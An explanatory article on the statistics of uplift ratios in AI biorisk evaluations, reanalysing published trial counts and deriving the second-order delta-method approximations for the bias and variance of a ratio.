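# Sampling error in ratio metrics for AI capability evaluations: when the second-order delta method is reliable

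## What does an uplift ratio measure, and why is it uncertain?

An uplift ratio compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. It divides the result with the model by a baseline result, which comes from people without the model or sometimes from an earlier or weaker model. If half of the people with the model complete a laboratory task, and a quarter of those with only the internet do, the uplift ratio is 2. AI developers run such comparisons to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, above all in biology, and they use the results to help decide on safeguards and release. Both rates come from samples of people, often very small ones, so repeating the same trial would give a different ratio.

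### Why evaluators need a baseline

A model that correctly answers a question about pathogens may add nothing to what a search engine already offers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools enable. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) similarly uses the internet as the comparison because it is the most accessible alternative. In Anthropic's trials of bioweapons planning, both groups had basic internet resources, and one group also had the company's model, Claude.

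Each group in such a trial is called an arm. Researchers usually assign people to the model arm or the baseline arm at random, which makes the two arms alike on average in everything except access to the model. An arm's success rate is the share of its members who complete the task, and the uplift ratio is the model arm's success rate divided by the baseline arm's. Statisticians call a ratio of success rates a risk ratio.

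An uplift ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what resources the baseline arm had. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies and were told that some studies restrict the baseline arm to basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. (They call this group the control and use "baseline" for reference points across studies.) A stronger baseline arm gives a smaller ratio for the same model. It is also getting harder to recruit people who will work without AI. *Cyborg evals* cites a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. To address this, *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people using the next generation of models with people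 using the current one. That ratio would measure improvement over current models, so a ratio of 2 would not mean the same thing as a ratio of 2 against a search engine.

An uplift ratio falls below 1 when people do worse with the model, even though the word "uplift" suggests an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label for this reason and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive or negative.

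### An invented trial with ten people per arm

Suppose 25% of all novices researchers might recruit would complete a task with the internet alone, and 50% would complete it with a model. The true uplift ratio, R, is then 2. The researchers don't know these rates, so they recruit 20 novices and put ten in each arm. They estimate R as X/Y, where X is the observed success rate in the model arm and Y is the observed success rate in the baseline arm.

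Sampling error is the difference between an observed rate and the true rate that comes from which ten people happened to take part. Its typical size is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the trial. For a success rate p and n independent people, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or 13.7 percentage points in the baseline arm and 15.8 in the model arm.

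On that measure the baseline arm looks slightly the more precise of the two. For a ratio, though, what matters is the size of the error relative to the rate, since a baseline rate that comes out a fifth too high divides the ratio by 1.2 whatever its level. The relative standard error, c, is the standard error divided by the true value:

c = √((1−p)/(np))

The relative standard error is 0.32 for the model arm (cX) and 0.55 for the baseline arm (cY), so the typical error in the denominator is more than half the denominator itself. The quantity np in the formula is the expected number of successes, which is 2.5 in the baseline arm. At low success rates, c depends almost entirely on np. A baseline arm of 1,000 people with a true rate of 0.25% also expects 2.5 successes, and its relative standard error is 0.63, slightly higher than the 0.55 for ten people at 25%.

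Now let the model arm score exactly the five successes one would expect, and let only the baseline arm vary.

| Baseline successes out of 10 | Uplift ratio if the model arm scores 5 | Chance of this baseline result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (division by zero) | 5.6% |
| 1 | 5.00 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 28.2% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.8% |
| 6 or more | below 1 | 2.0% |

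One participant's result can change the ratio substantially. If one of the two successful baseline participants had failed, the measured uplift would have been fivefold instead of 2.5-fold. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety evaluator. When results in both arms vary by chance, about 12% of trials like this one produce a ratio of at least 5 even though the true ratio is 2. In another 17%, the model arm does no better than the baseline arm.

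### Why errors in the denominator are lopsided

Errors in the numerator affect the ratio symmetrically. If the baseline is held at its true value of 25%, one fewer model success than expected gives a ratio of 1.6 and one more gives 2.4, each 0.4 away from the true ratio of 2.

Errors in the denominator do not affect the ratio symmetrically. Suppose the true ratio is 2, with the model arm fixed at 50% and 2.5 baseline successes expected. One success fewer, 1.5, gives a ratio of 3.33, which is 1.33 too high. One more, 3.5, gives 1.43, which is only 0.57 too low. (Half-successes are impossible, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) Because the curve 1/Y is steep near zero and flattens as Y grows, a low baseline result raises the ratio more than an equally unusual high one lowers it. The ratio is therefore too high on average, even when the baseline errors cancel. For example, baseline rates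 of 10% and 40% average to the true 25%, but the ratios they produce, 5 and 1.25, average 3.1. This is Jensen's inequality: for a curve that bends upward, the average of its values exceeds its value at the average.

The consequence is bias, which *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* defines as the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value on average. In the invented trial, X and Y are unbiased because over many repetitions they average their true values, 50% and 25%. The true ratio is therefore 2, but the reported ratio averages 2.45, excluding the 5.6% of trials in which nobody in the baseline arm succeeds, so its bias is 0.45.

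About 40% of such trials give a ratio above 2 and 42% give one below 2, but the average is too high because the overestimates are larger than the underestimates. A reader with one published ratio therefore cannot correct it by assuming that it is too high. Bias describes the average over many trials, and for a single small trial the spread is the bigger problem. The second-order delta method approximates both the bias and the spread from the relative standard errors and the correlation between X and Y.

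Researchers usually express the spread as a confidence interval, a range calculated from the data. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Small samples can reduce coverage even for a single rate, before one rate is divided by another. A common textbook interval for a single rate extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the observed rate. For the baseline arm of the invented trial, this interval contains the true rate of 25% in only 92.4% of repetitions, partly because the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0% when the arm has no successes.

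### The ratio, the difference and the odds ratio

A ratio is one of several ways to compare two rates. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of a standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, lists the risk ratio alongside the risk difference and the odds ratio. The risk difference is the model rate minus the baseline rate. The odds ratio is the odds of success in one arm divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are p/(1−p) and p is the chance of success.

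| Success rate, baseline → model | Uplift ratio | Difference in rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 3% | 3 | 2 points | 3.06 |
| 25% → 50% | 2 | 25 points | 3 |
| 30% → 90% | 3 | 60 points | 21 |

The first and last rows are both threefold uplifts. Among 1,000 people who attempt the task, the first model produces 20 additional successes, and nearly everyone still fails. The last model produces 600 more, so that nearly everyone succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units, which they argue allows meaningful comparison across tasks and studies. But the table suggests that a ratio without its two underlying rates leaves out most of what a decision-maker would want to know. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report effects in original units as well as standardised ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

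Odds ratios need even more care, because readers easily mistake them for ratios of rates. The two are nearly equal for rare events but differ much more for common ones. In an example from training slides by Cochrane, the organisation behind the handbook, 5 people out of 65 have a headache, so the risk is 0.077 and the odds are 0.083. When 130 people out of 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71. This is why the odds ratio in the last row is 21 for a model that made success three times as likely.

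The uplift ratio also has a ceiling, since no success rate exceeds 100%. Against a baseline of 30%, the ratio cannot exceed 3.33. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that if most of the comparison group can finish the task, the experiment will not find uplift even where it exists. They recommend tasks that almost nobody completes without AI. However, such tasks make the ratio harder to estimate, because they push the denominator towards zero, where 1/Y is steepest and small samples are least informative.

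### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Sampling error shrinks as trials grow, and quadrupling the number of people halves the standard error. Other errors stay the same size, and no formula based on standard errors accounts for them.

Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out the model's best possible performance, can lower an uplift ratio. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, that a low score may reflect the model's limits, poor elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to get around. For this reason, Anthropic gave participants in its planning trials a version of Claude without safeguards. The users' skill matters too. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use the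 tools. Both problems make the numerator too low for safety evaluators, who often want to know what determined users could eventually do.

The denominator has the same problem when people in the baseline arm use AI without disclosing it. Suppose that one in five of them does so in the invented trial, and that these people succeed as often as those in the model arm. The baseline success rate rises from 25% to 30%, and the ratio that the trial estimates falls from 2 to 1.67, regardless of sample size.

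Tasks and participants may also fail to represent the activity of concern. Anthropic calls its written planning trials imperfect proxies because real attempts also depend on access to materials, persistence and hands-on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students or professionals stand in for them. A trial can usually test only one route to the goal, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that finding no uplift on that route does not rule it out on others.

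Grading can distort the ratio as well. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that researchers who know which outputs came from the model arm may score them more favourably, and that fluent or wordy AI text can raise scores without any gain in skill. It recommends blinding graders to the arm and checking how far they agree. Blinding alone would not be enough, because errors made at the same rate in both arms also change the ratio. If graders in the invented trial wrongly pass one failure in ten in both arms, the baseline rate rises to 32.5% and the model rate to 55%. The ratio drops to 1.69, and a very large trial would give a narrow confidence interval around that wrong value.

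## How much data stands behind published uplift ratios?

Uplift trials produce little data for the effort they take, because each data point is a person attempting a long task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or more than 22,000 hours in total. Nine completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI models and five without.

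Other trials are smaller. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks. Developers also publish results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one with seven chemists in the model arm and three in the baseline arm. Romero-Severson and colleagues' laboratory pilot at Los Alamos had about ten participants and found no statistically significant difference.

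| Trial | People with the model / baseline | Baseline result | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, main sequence | 77 / 76 | 6.6% completed it | 0.79 |
| Biology questions and programming | 57 in total, 10 of them in both conditions | about 5% correct | 4.16 |
| Written plans, Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | average grade 25% | 2.53 |
| Written plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 per group | average grade 25% | 1.70 |
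| Chemistry plans, Claude Mythos 5 | 7 / 3 | no figure | "moderate" |

The last column mixes different quantities. Only the 0.79 is a ratio of success rates. The 4.16 compares odds, the 2.53 and 1.70 compare average grades, and "moderate" is a rating in words.

### Counts from the largest trial

Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to the two arms. Everyone could use the internet, and participants in the model arm could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. The researchers blocked AI tools in the baseline arm, although 4 of its 76 participants later reported using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

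Participants worked alone on five tasks, and assessors who did not know which arm each participant was in judged each result as a pass or a fail. The preregistered primary outcome was passing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of 77 people in the model arm did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the baseline arm (6.6%), which gives the ratio of 0.79.

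For the separate tasks, the main results table gives ratios and differences in place of counts, but each pair is enough to recover the counts. The model rate is the ratio times the baseline rate, so the difference between the rates is the baseline rate times (ratio − 1). Rearranging gives

baseline rate = difference / (ratio − 1).

For virus production, the published ratio is 1.535 and the difference is 6.3 percentage points. The baseline rate is therefore 0.063/0.535, or 11.8%, which is 9 people out of 76. Multiplying by 1.535 gives 18.1% for the model arm, or 14 people out of 77. The counts below reproduce every published ratio and difference to the last printed digit.

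| Task | Passed with the model (of 77) | Passed in the baseline arm (of 76) | Ratio | Published 95% interval | Baseline relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 | 0.06 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 | 0.10 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 | 0.24 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 | 0.31 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 | 0.43 |
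| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 | 0.43 |

The intervals are Koopman score intervals, a standard choice for the ratio of two success rates. The last column uses the observed baseline rate because the true rate is unknown.

Every row is based on the same 153 people, but the ratios vary widely in precision because the number of successes differs. The upper end of the interval is 1.4 times the lower end for micropipetting and 11 times the lower end for the three core tasks together. In cell culture, one more or one fewer baseline success would move the ratio from 1.25 to 1.22 or 1.28. In RNA quantification, where only five baseline participants passed, the same change would move it from 1.58 to 1.32 or 1.97. Knowing that the trial had 153 participants is therefore little help in judging how well it measured any particular ratio.

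Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also replaced their planned z-test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, with Fisher's exact test, which calculates probabilities directly from the counts. They made the change before they learned who was in which arm. With all participants included, no task showed a statistically significant difference. Cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059, the chance of a difference at least that large in the model's favour if the model had no effect.

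The cell culture result becomes statistically significant if the analysis covers only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 51 of 64 people passed with the model and 40 of 64 without it, a ratio of 1.28 with a P value of 0.025. This ratio is barely different from the one for all 153 participants, so it is weak grounds for a stronger conclusion. The result from all participants is safer because random assignment can't guarantee that the two groups are still comparable once people with lower attendance are excluded.

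The counts also depend on the pass mark. After the trial, but again before learning who was in which arm, the researchers cut the required yield for virus production to a fifth of the original. They had given participants too little starting material to reach the original mark reliably, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. The correction is reasonable, but the 14 and the 9 in the table are counts at the new mark, and a stricter mark could have left fewer successes in both arms.

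### A baseline lower than planned

Hong and colleagues had expected larger counts. They assumed that 18.8% of the baseline arm and 40.4% of the model arm would pass the three core tasks, a ratio of 2.15. If that effect was real, a trial with about 75 people per arm would have a 90% chance of a statistically significant result (90% power). On those assumptions, about 14 people in the baseline arm and about 31 in the model arm would have succeeded, but the actual counts were five in the baseline arm and four in the model arm.

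The error came from two of the three tasks.

| Core task | Baseline rate assumed | Baseline rate observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% |

The combined rate also depends on how strongly success on one task correlates with success on the others. If success on each task were independent, the combined rate would be the product of the three assumed rates, 13.0%. The planners got 18.8% because they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production.

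Far more people passed all three tasks than would be expected if the tasks were independent. The observed rates multiply to only 1.2%, or about one person in the baseline arm, but five people passed all three. Part of the reason is that participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. They did not have to pass cloning first, yet five of the nine baseline participants who produced the virus had also passed cloning, compared with 14 of 76 in the whole arm. Some people were better at laboratory work, or more persistent. An evaluator who multiplies task rates to predict the success rate for a whole sequence could be wrong by a factor of five.

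Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% for the baseline arm and 27.0% for the model arm. Their ratio of 2.25 is close to the planners' 2.15, even though they expected both rates to be about a third lower than the planners did. People may find it easier to agree on a ratio than on the underlying rates, but the rates determine how much data a trial will produce.

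The trial therefore cannot settle the question its planners asked. Its interval for the three core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned ratio, the forecast ratio and a fourfold reduction in the chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, these odds ratios correspond to uplift ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that the model provides no uplift.

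### Many results from the same people

When successes are scarce, researchers can combine data from several tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in skill between participants and assuming that the AI model's effects were similar across tasks. They estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.) The probability that the ratio exceeds 1 was 85.5%.

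The "1.4-fold" figure in the paper's summary is an estimate from a statistical model, though it is easy to mistake for an observed result. For the three core tasks, the same model gives 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the core sequence has only nine successes and the model also uses the other results. Whether this improves the estimate depends on whether the effects are similar across tasks, and the transcripts give some reason to doubt that they are. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

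There is also more than one way to combine the tasks. Adding up all the passes gives 150 in the model arm and 129 in the baseline arm, for a ratio of only 1.15. Micropipetting and cell culture account for 101 of the 129 baseline passes, and neither leaves much room for a large ratio. Micropipetting had a baseline of 78%, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. The Bayesian model works with odds, and the same increase in odds multiplies a low success rate by more than a high one. Its figure for a typical task can therefore be well above 1.15 even though both figures come from the same data.

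Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift above 2.6 is unlikely. This conclusion is more informative than any the core sequence alone could support, but it holds only for tasks similar to these five and for models from mid-2025.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, more people in the model arm than in the baseline arm completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps are sequential and a participant who gets far into a task counts at every step along the way. A few capable people assigned to the model arm by chance could therefore raise its results at many steps. A separate analysis for each task, which used the furthest step each person reached, put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96%. That supports a modest benefit in progressing through the tasks, though not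 in finishing them.

Zhang and colleagues designed their study to get many results from few people. Ten participants without a science or engineering background worked through six sets of biology questions over two months, 206 questions in all, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. In this within-person design, each participant serves as their own comparison, so the result can't be due to a difference in ability between two groups. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and worked on long programming tasks. They followed a between-person design, in which each person worked under only one condition, and usually did a single task.

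The headline figure of 4.16 covers both groups. Its precision is hard to judge from the number of questions, because answers by the same person tend to be similar. Ten people who answer 206 questions give good information about themselves but less about novices in general.

The counts for individual question sets are small too. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the success rate was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, a ratio of 5.4. There were 60 questions with two participants each. The baseline rate reflects about three correct answers if that means one participant per condition, and about six if it means two. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar set of 40 questions, the rates were 41.3% and 10.4%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the larger gap, which it is in percentage points (31 against 23), but its ratio is smaller,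 at 4.0. The virology test has the higher ratio but a lower baseline rate, and probably fewer baseline successes behind it.

An even clearer case may be a programming task about breaking down gene fragments, which showed the largest difference in the study. The average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without, a ratio of 4.7. These averages match seven passes out of nine and one out of six, which add up to the 15 participants listed for the task. These counts are a reconstruction, and partial credit could produce the same averages in other ways. But if they are right, only one person passed without models, and the ratio would have been undefined if that person had failed.

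### Odds, grades and ratings

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper labels this interval as one for an odds ratio, although most readers would take the figure to mean that these novices answered correctly 4.16 times as often. The paper also reports that success rates rose from about 5% to over 17%.

The arithmetic confirms that 4.16 is an odds ratio. At a success rate of 5%, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a success rate of 18%, which is close to the 17% rate with models. If 4.16 were a ratio of success rates, the rate with models would have been about 21%. The uplift ratio is 17/5, or roughly 3.4. If the baseline is held at 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to uplift ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3, although this ignores uncertainty in the baseline.

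The wording overstates the uplift by about a fifth, which does not change the conclusion that models helped a great deal. In the gene-fragment task, where success rates were higher, the same wording would have turned a ratio of 4.7 into 17.5. The wording also distorts comparisons between studies. Comparing 4.16 with the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates, makes the gap between written tasks and laboratory work look larger than it is.

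The ratios in Anthropic's 2025 trial compare average grades rather than the shares of participants who succeeded. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average grade was 25% ± 13% in the baseline group, 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing the averages gives the reported ratios of 2.53 and 1.70, apart from rounding. Every participant made at least one critical error, so if success meant a plan without such errors, the success rate would be zero in every group and the ratios would be undefined.

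Grades carry more information per person than a pass or fail, which is one reason to use them with such small groups. The passage does not define the "±", so how much more is unclear here. If the "±" is the standard deviation between participants, the relative standard error of the baseline average is about 0.17 for a group of nine. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the relative standard error is about 0.27. It could in principle be the standard error itself, which would give 0.52, but only if nearly all the individual grades were close to 0% or 100%.

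Both ratios share one baseline group, so they would rise or fall together. If different participants in that group had averaged 20%, the ratios would have been 3.15 and 2.10, and if they had averaged 30%, 2.10 and 1.40. Comparing the models directly avoids this problem, since 63% divided by 42% is 1.5 whatever the baseline group scored. *Cyborg evals* proposes a similar comparison between model generations. The direct comparison is still flawed here, because Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

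The grading can also change after a trial. When Deloitte revised its rubric, Anthropic restated the ratio for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53. Ratios from different rounds are comparable only if the rounds used the same rubric and similar participants and tasks. Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, compared with 2.53 for its predecessor. The Opus 4.5 trial tested biologists with PhDs on a different task, so the drop is not evidence that the newer model was less helpful.

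In the June 2026 card, Anthropic describes the uplift mostly in words. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, all working independently. Anthropic reports that uplift "clustered at moderate" and that the model group did significantly better. A ratio would have added little, because with three people in the baseline arm, a pass-or-fail outcome allows only four possible rates (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%). In a biological planning trial, five teams of three people reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. These are the participants' own impressions and do not replace a measured baseline.

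A third exercise in the same card compared six teams that all had the model. Three paired an expert in using AI with a specialist in plant disease, and three paired one with a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is weak evidence, because if all six teams had been equally good, at least two generalist teams would still have outranked every specialist team by chance one time in five.

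The graders of that exercise also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams needed 16 hours. Assuming eight-hour working days, the average estimate implies that the model made the work about 36 times as fast, with a full range of 20 to 48 times. This is far larger than any ratio from the controlled trials. But nobody measured the time without AI, so a formula for sampling error cannot show how uncertain that time is.

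## How is the second-order approximation derived, and what does it leave out?

Finding the exact average of an uplift ratio requires adding up the ratios for every possible pair of results, each weighted by its probability. The delta method avoids this sum by replacing the ratio x/y with a polynomial that closely matches it near the true means of X and Y. The average of a polynomial depends only on simple quantities such as variances. In *Explanation of the delta method*, Feiveson writes that the estimate must have a high probability of being close to its mean. This condition is harder to meet in trials with five or nine baseline successes, so it matters which terms the usual formulas drop.

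### Expanding the ratio around the true means

Let μX and μY be the true means of X and Y, so that R = μX/μY. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point using its derivatives at that point. The derivatives of f(x, y) = x/y up to second order are as follows.

| Derivative | At any x and y | At the true means |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to x | 1/y | 1/μY |
| With respect to y | −x/y² | −μX/μY² |
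| Twice with respect to x | 0 | 0 |
| Once with respect to each | −1/y² | −1/μY² |
| Twice with respect to y | 2x/y³ | 2μX/μY³ |

Each first derivative multiplies the deviation of its variable from the mean. A second derivative taken twice in the same variable multiplies half the squared deviation, and the mixed derivative multiplies the product of the two deviations. Adding all of this to R gives

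X/Y ≈ R + (X − μX)/μY − μX(Y − μY)/μY² − (X − μX)(Y − μY)/μY² + μX(Y − μY)²/μY³.

The expression is shorter in terms of relative errors. Let a = (X − μX)/μX and b = (Y − μY)/μY, so that b = 0.2 means a baseline result one fifth too high. Then

X/Y ≈ R(1 + a − b − ab + b²).

The terms a and −b are linear, and −ab and b² are quadratic. The polynomial is close for small errors and poor for large ones. Suppose the model arm scores exactly its true rate, so a = 0. If the baseline comes out a fifth too low, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times R, and the polynomial gives 1.24. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, one baseline success where 2.5 were expected means b = −0.6. The ratio is 2.5 times R, but the polynomial gives only 1.96. With five baseline successes, b = 1, and the ratio is 0.5 times R, but the polynomial gives 1.

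A geometric series leads to the same expression, because X/Y = R(1 + a)/(1 + b) and 1/(1 + b) = 1 − b + b² − b³ + … . Seshadri and Pal Majumder (2026), in *Weighted spatial averages with missing observations*, use this series for average rainfall across gauges that sometimes fail to report, where the denominator is the total weight of the gauges that did report. The series makes it easy to write further terms, and *a* never appears above the first power because the ratio is linear in X.

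### The average of the ratio

X and Y are unbiased, so a and b each average zero and the linear terms drop out. The average of b² is cY², by the definition of the relative standard error, and the average of ab is ρ·cX·cY. This leaves

mean of X/Y ≈ R(1 + cY² − ρ·cX·cY).

The term cY² is the bias caused by the curvature of 1/Y. The approximate bias does not depend on cX², the model arm's relative variance, so adding people to the model arm alone makes the ratio more precise but does not reduce its bias.

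The last term matters only if X and Y are correlated. If the correlation is positive, a low baseline usually comes with a low model result in the numerator, so the ratio is inflated less often. The correlation ρ is effectively zero in a trial that randomly assigns separate people to each arm, but it can be well above zero when the same people or tasks supply both results.

### The variance of the ratio

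For the variance, the usual derivation keeps only the linear terms, R(1 + a − b). The variance of a − b is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

variance of X/Y ≈ R²(cX² + cY² − 2ρ·cX·cY).

The two relative variances add, so the less precise arm contributes more to the total. A positive correlation reduces the total because errors in the same direction partly cancel in the division. If cX = cY and ρ = 1, X and Y always rise and fall by the same proportion, so the ratio never changes. In this case, the formulas correctly give a mean of exactly R and a variance of zero.

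The correlation term can be large. In a small example by Seshadri and Pal Majumder, four gauges each report half the time, so the squared relative standard error of the denominator is 0.25. Treating the denominator as fixed gives a variance nearly three times too large, while the formula above comes within about 7% of the exact value. In this example, a gauge that fails to report lowers both the numerator and the denominator, which cancels some of the error in the ratio. This cancellation does not occur when the numerator and denominator come from two separate arms.

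In the invented trial, with true rates of 50% and 25% and ten people per arm, the calculation runs as follows.

- Model arm: cX² = 0.5/5 = 0.1.
- Baseline arm: cY² = 0.75/2.5 = 0.3.
- Mean: 2 × (1 + 0.3) = 2.6, a bias of 0.6.
- Variance: 2² × (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.6, which is a standard error of 1.26.

Three quarters of the variance comes from the baseline arm. The exact mean, excluding trials with no baseline successes, is 2.45, so the formula overstates the bias here. If the two results had the same relative standard errors but a correlation of 0.5, the approximate mean would fall to 2.43 and the standard error to 0.95.

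Inverting the ratio changes the bias but not the relative standard error. The inverse ratio has a true value of 0.5 and an approximate mean of 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55, which is 10% too high. The same formula gives a mean that is 30% too high for the uplift ratio. The variance formula treats the two arms alike, so it gives a standard error of 63% of the true value for both ratios.

### Where the formulas come from

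*Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio*, a set of course notes with the full derivation, cites Stuart and Ord's edition of *Kendall's Advanced Theory of Statistics*. The expansion is much older. Early twentieth-century statisticians used it for "indices", their word for ratios of two measurements. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, drops all terms above the second order and shows that two ratios with a common denominator are correlated even when the underlying measurements are not. Anthropic's 2025 ratios for two models have a common denominator because they use the same baseline group. If the measurements are equally variable, the correlation is about 0.5. *A Study of Index Correlations*, from 1914, warns that such results assume deviations are small compared with the mean.

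Survey statisticians needed the same formulas, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* is the classic account of ratio estimators in surveys. *Estimation of a Ratio and the δ-method* (Zuev, 2013) gives a typical example. To estimate the share of men who are unemployed, a survey samples households and divides the number of unemployed men it finds by the total number of men it finds. Both numbers depend on which households the survey reached. The survey formulas multiply the bias and the variance by 1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1), where n is the number of households sampled and N is the number of households in the population. This factor is close to 1 for a small sample from a large population and reaches zero when the survey covers every household. Uplift trials can ignore it because they recruit a few dozen people to represent a much larger group.

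### What "second-order" refers to

The usual formulas approximate the mean to second order but the variance only to first order, as *Graphon Mixtures* (2025), a paper on models of networks, points out. The variance formula stops at first order mostly for convenience. *Stochastic Gene Expression Model of Nuclear-to-Cell Ratio Homeostasis* (2024), which uses the same formulas for the size of cell nuclei, keeps only linear terms for the variance because the higher moments are difficult to calculate.

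The approximation uses quadratic terms for the mean but only linear terms for the variance, because these capture the leading effect of sampling error on each. The linear terms average zero, so the leading bias in the mean comes from the quadratic terms, while the largest part of the variance comes from the linear terms. Both effects are proportional to 1/n.

Mixing degrees within the variance itself causes real trouble, as the lecture notes *Moment Approximations* warn. A variance equals the average of the square minus the square of the average. For independent arms, the linear expansion gives R²(1 + cX² + cY²) for the average of the square. Someone who then subtracts the square of the corrected mean, R²(1 + cY²)², gets R²(cX² − cY² − cY⁴). In the invented trial this is −1.16, and a variance cannot be negative. (The same notes have a misprint in their own ratio example, where the final formula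 for the mean has a minus sign before the curvature term. The line above has the correct plus.)

The main text of the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, which laboratories have used since the 1990s, long included higher-order terms for the variance but no correction to the estimate, as Bich (2025) explains in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*. Nobody had noticed the omission, according to a meeting record of the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures. The draft amendment, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), adds to the estimate half of each second derivative times the squared uncertainty. The version now in force is ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026). For a ratio with independent inputs, the added term is R·cY², the same as the bias term above.

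An evaluator who copies that correction unchanged will get the sign wrong. The guide uses a probability distribution to describe what a laboratory knows about the true value and reports the mean of that distribution, so it adds the term to the calculated ratio. In repeated sampling, the observed ratio is already too high on average, so removing the bias means subtracting the term.

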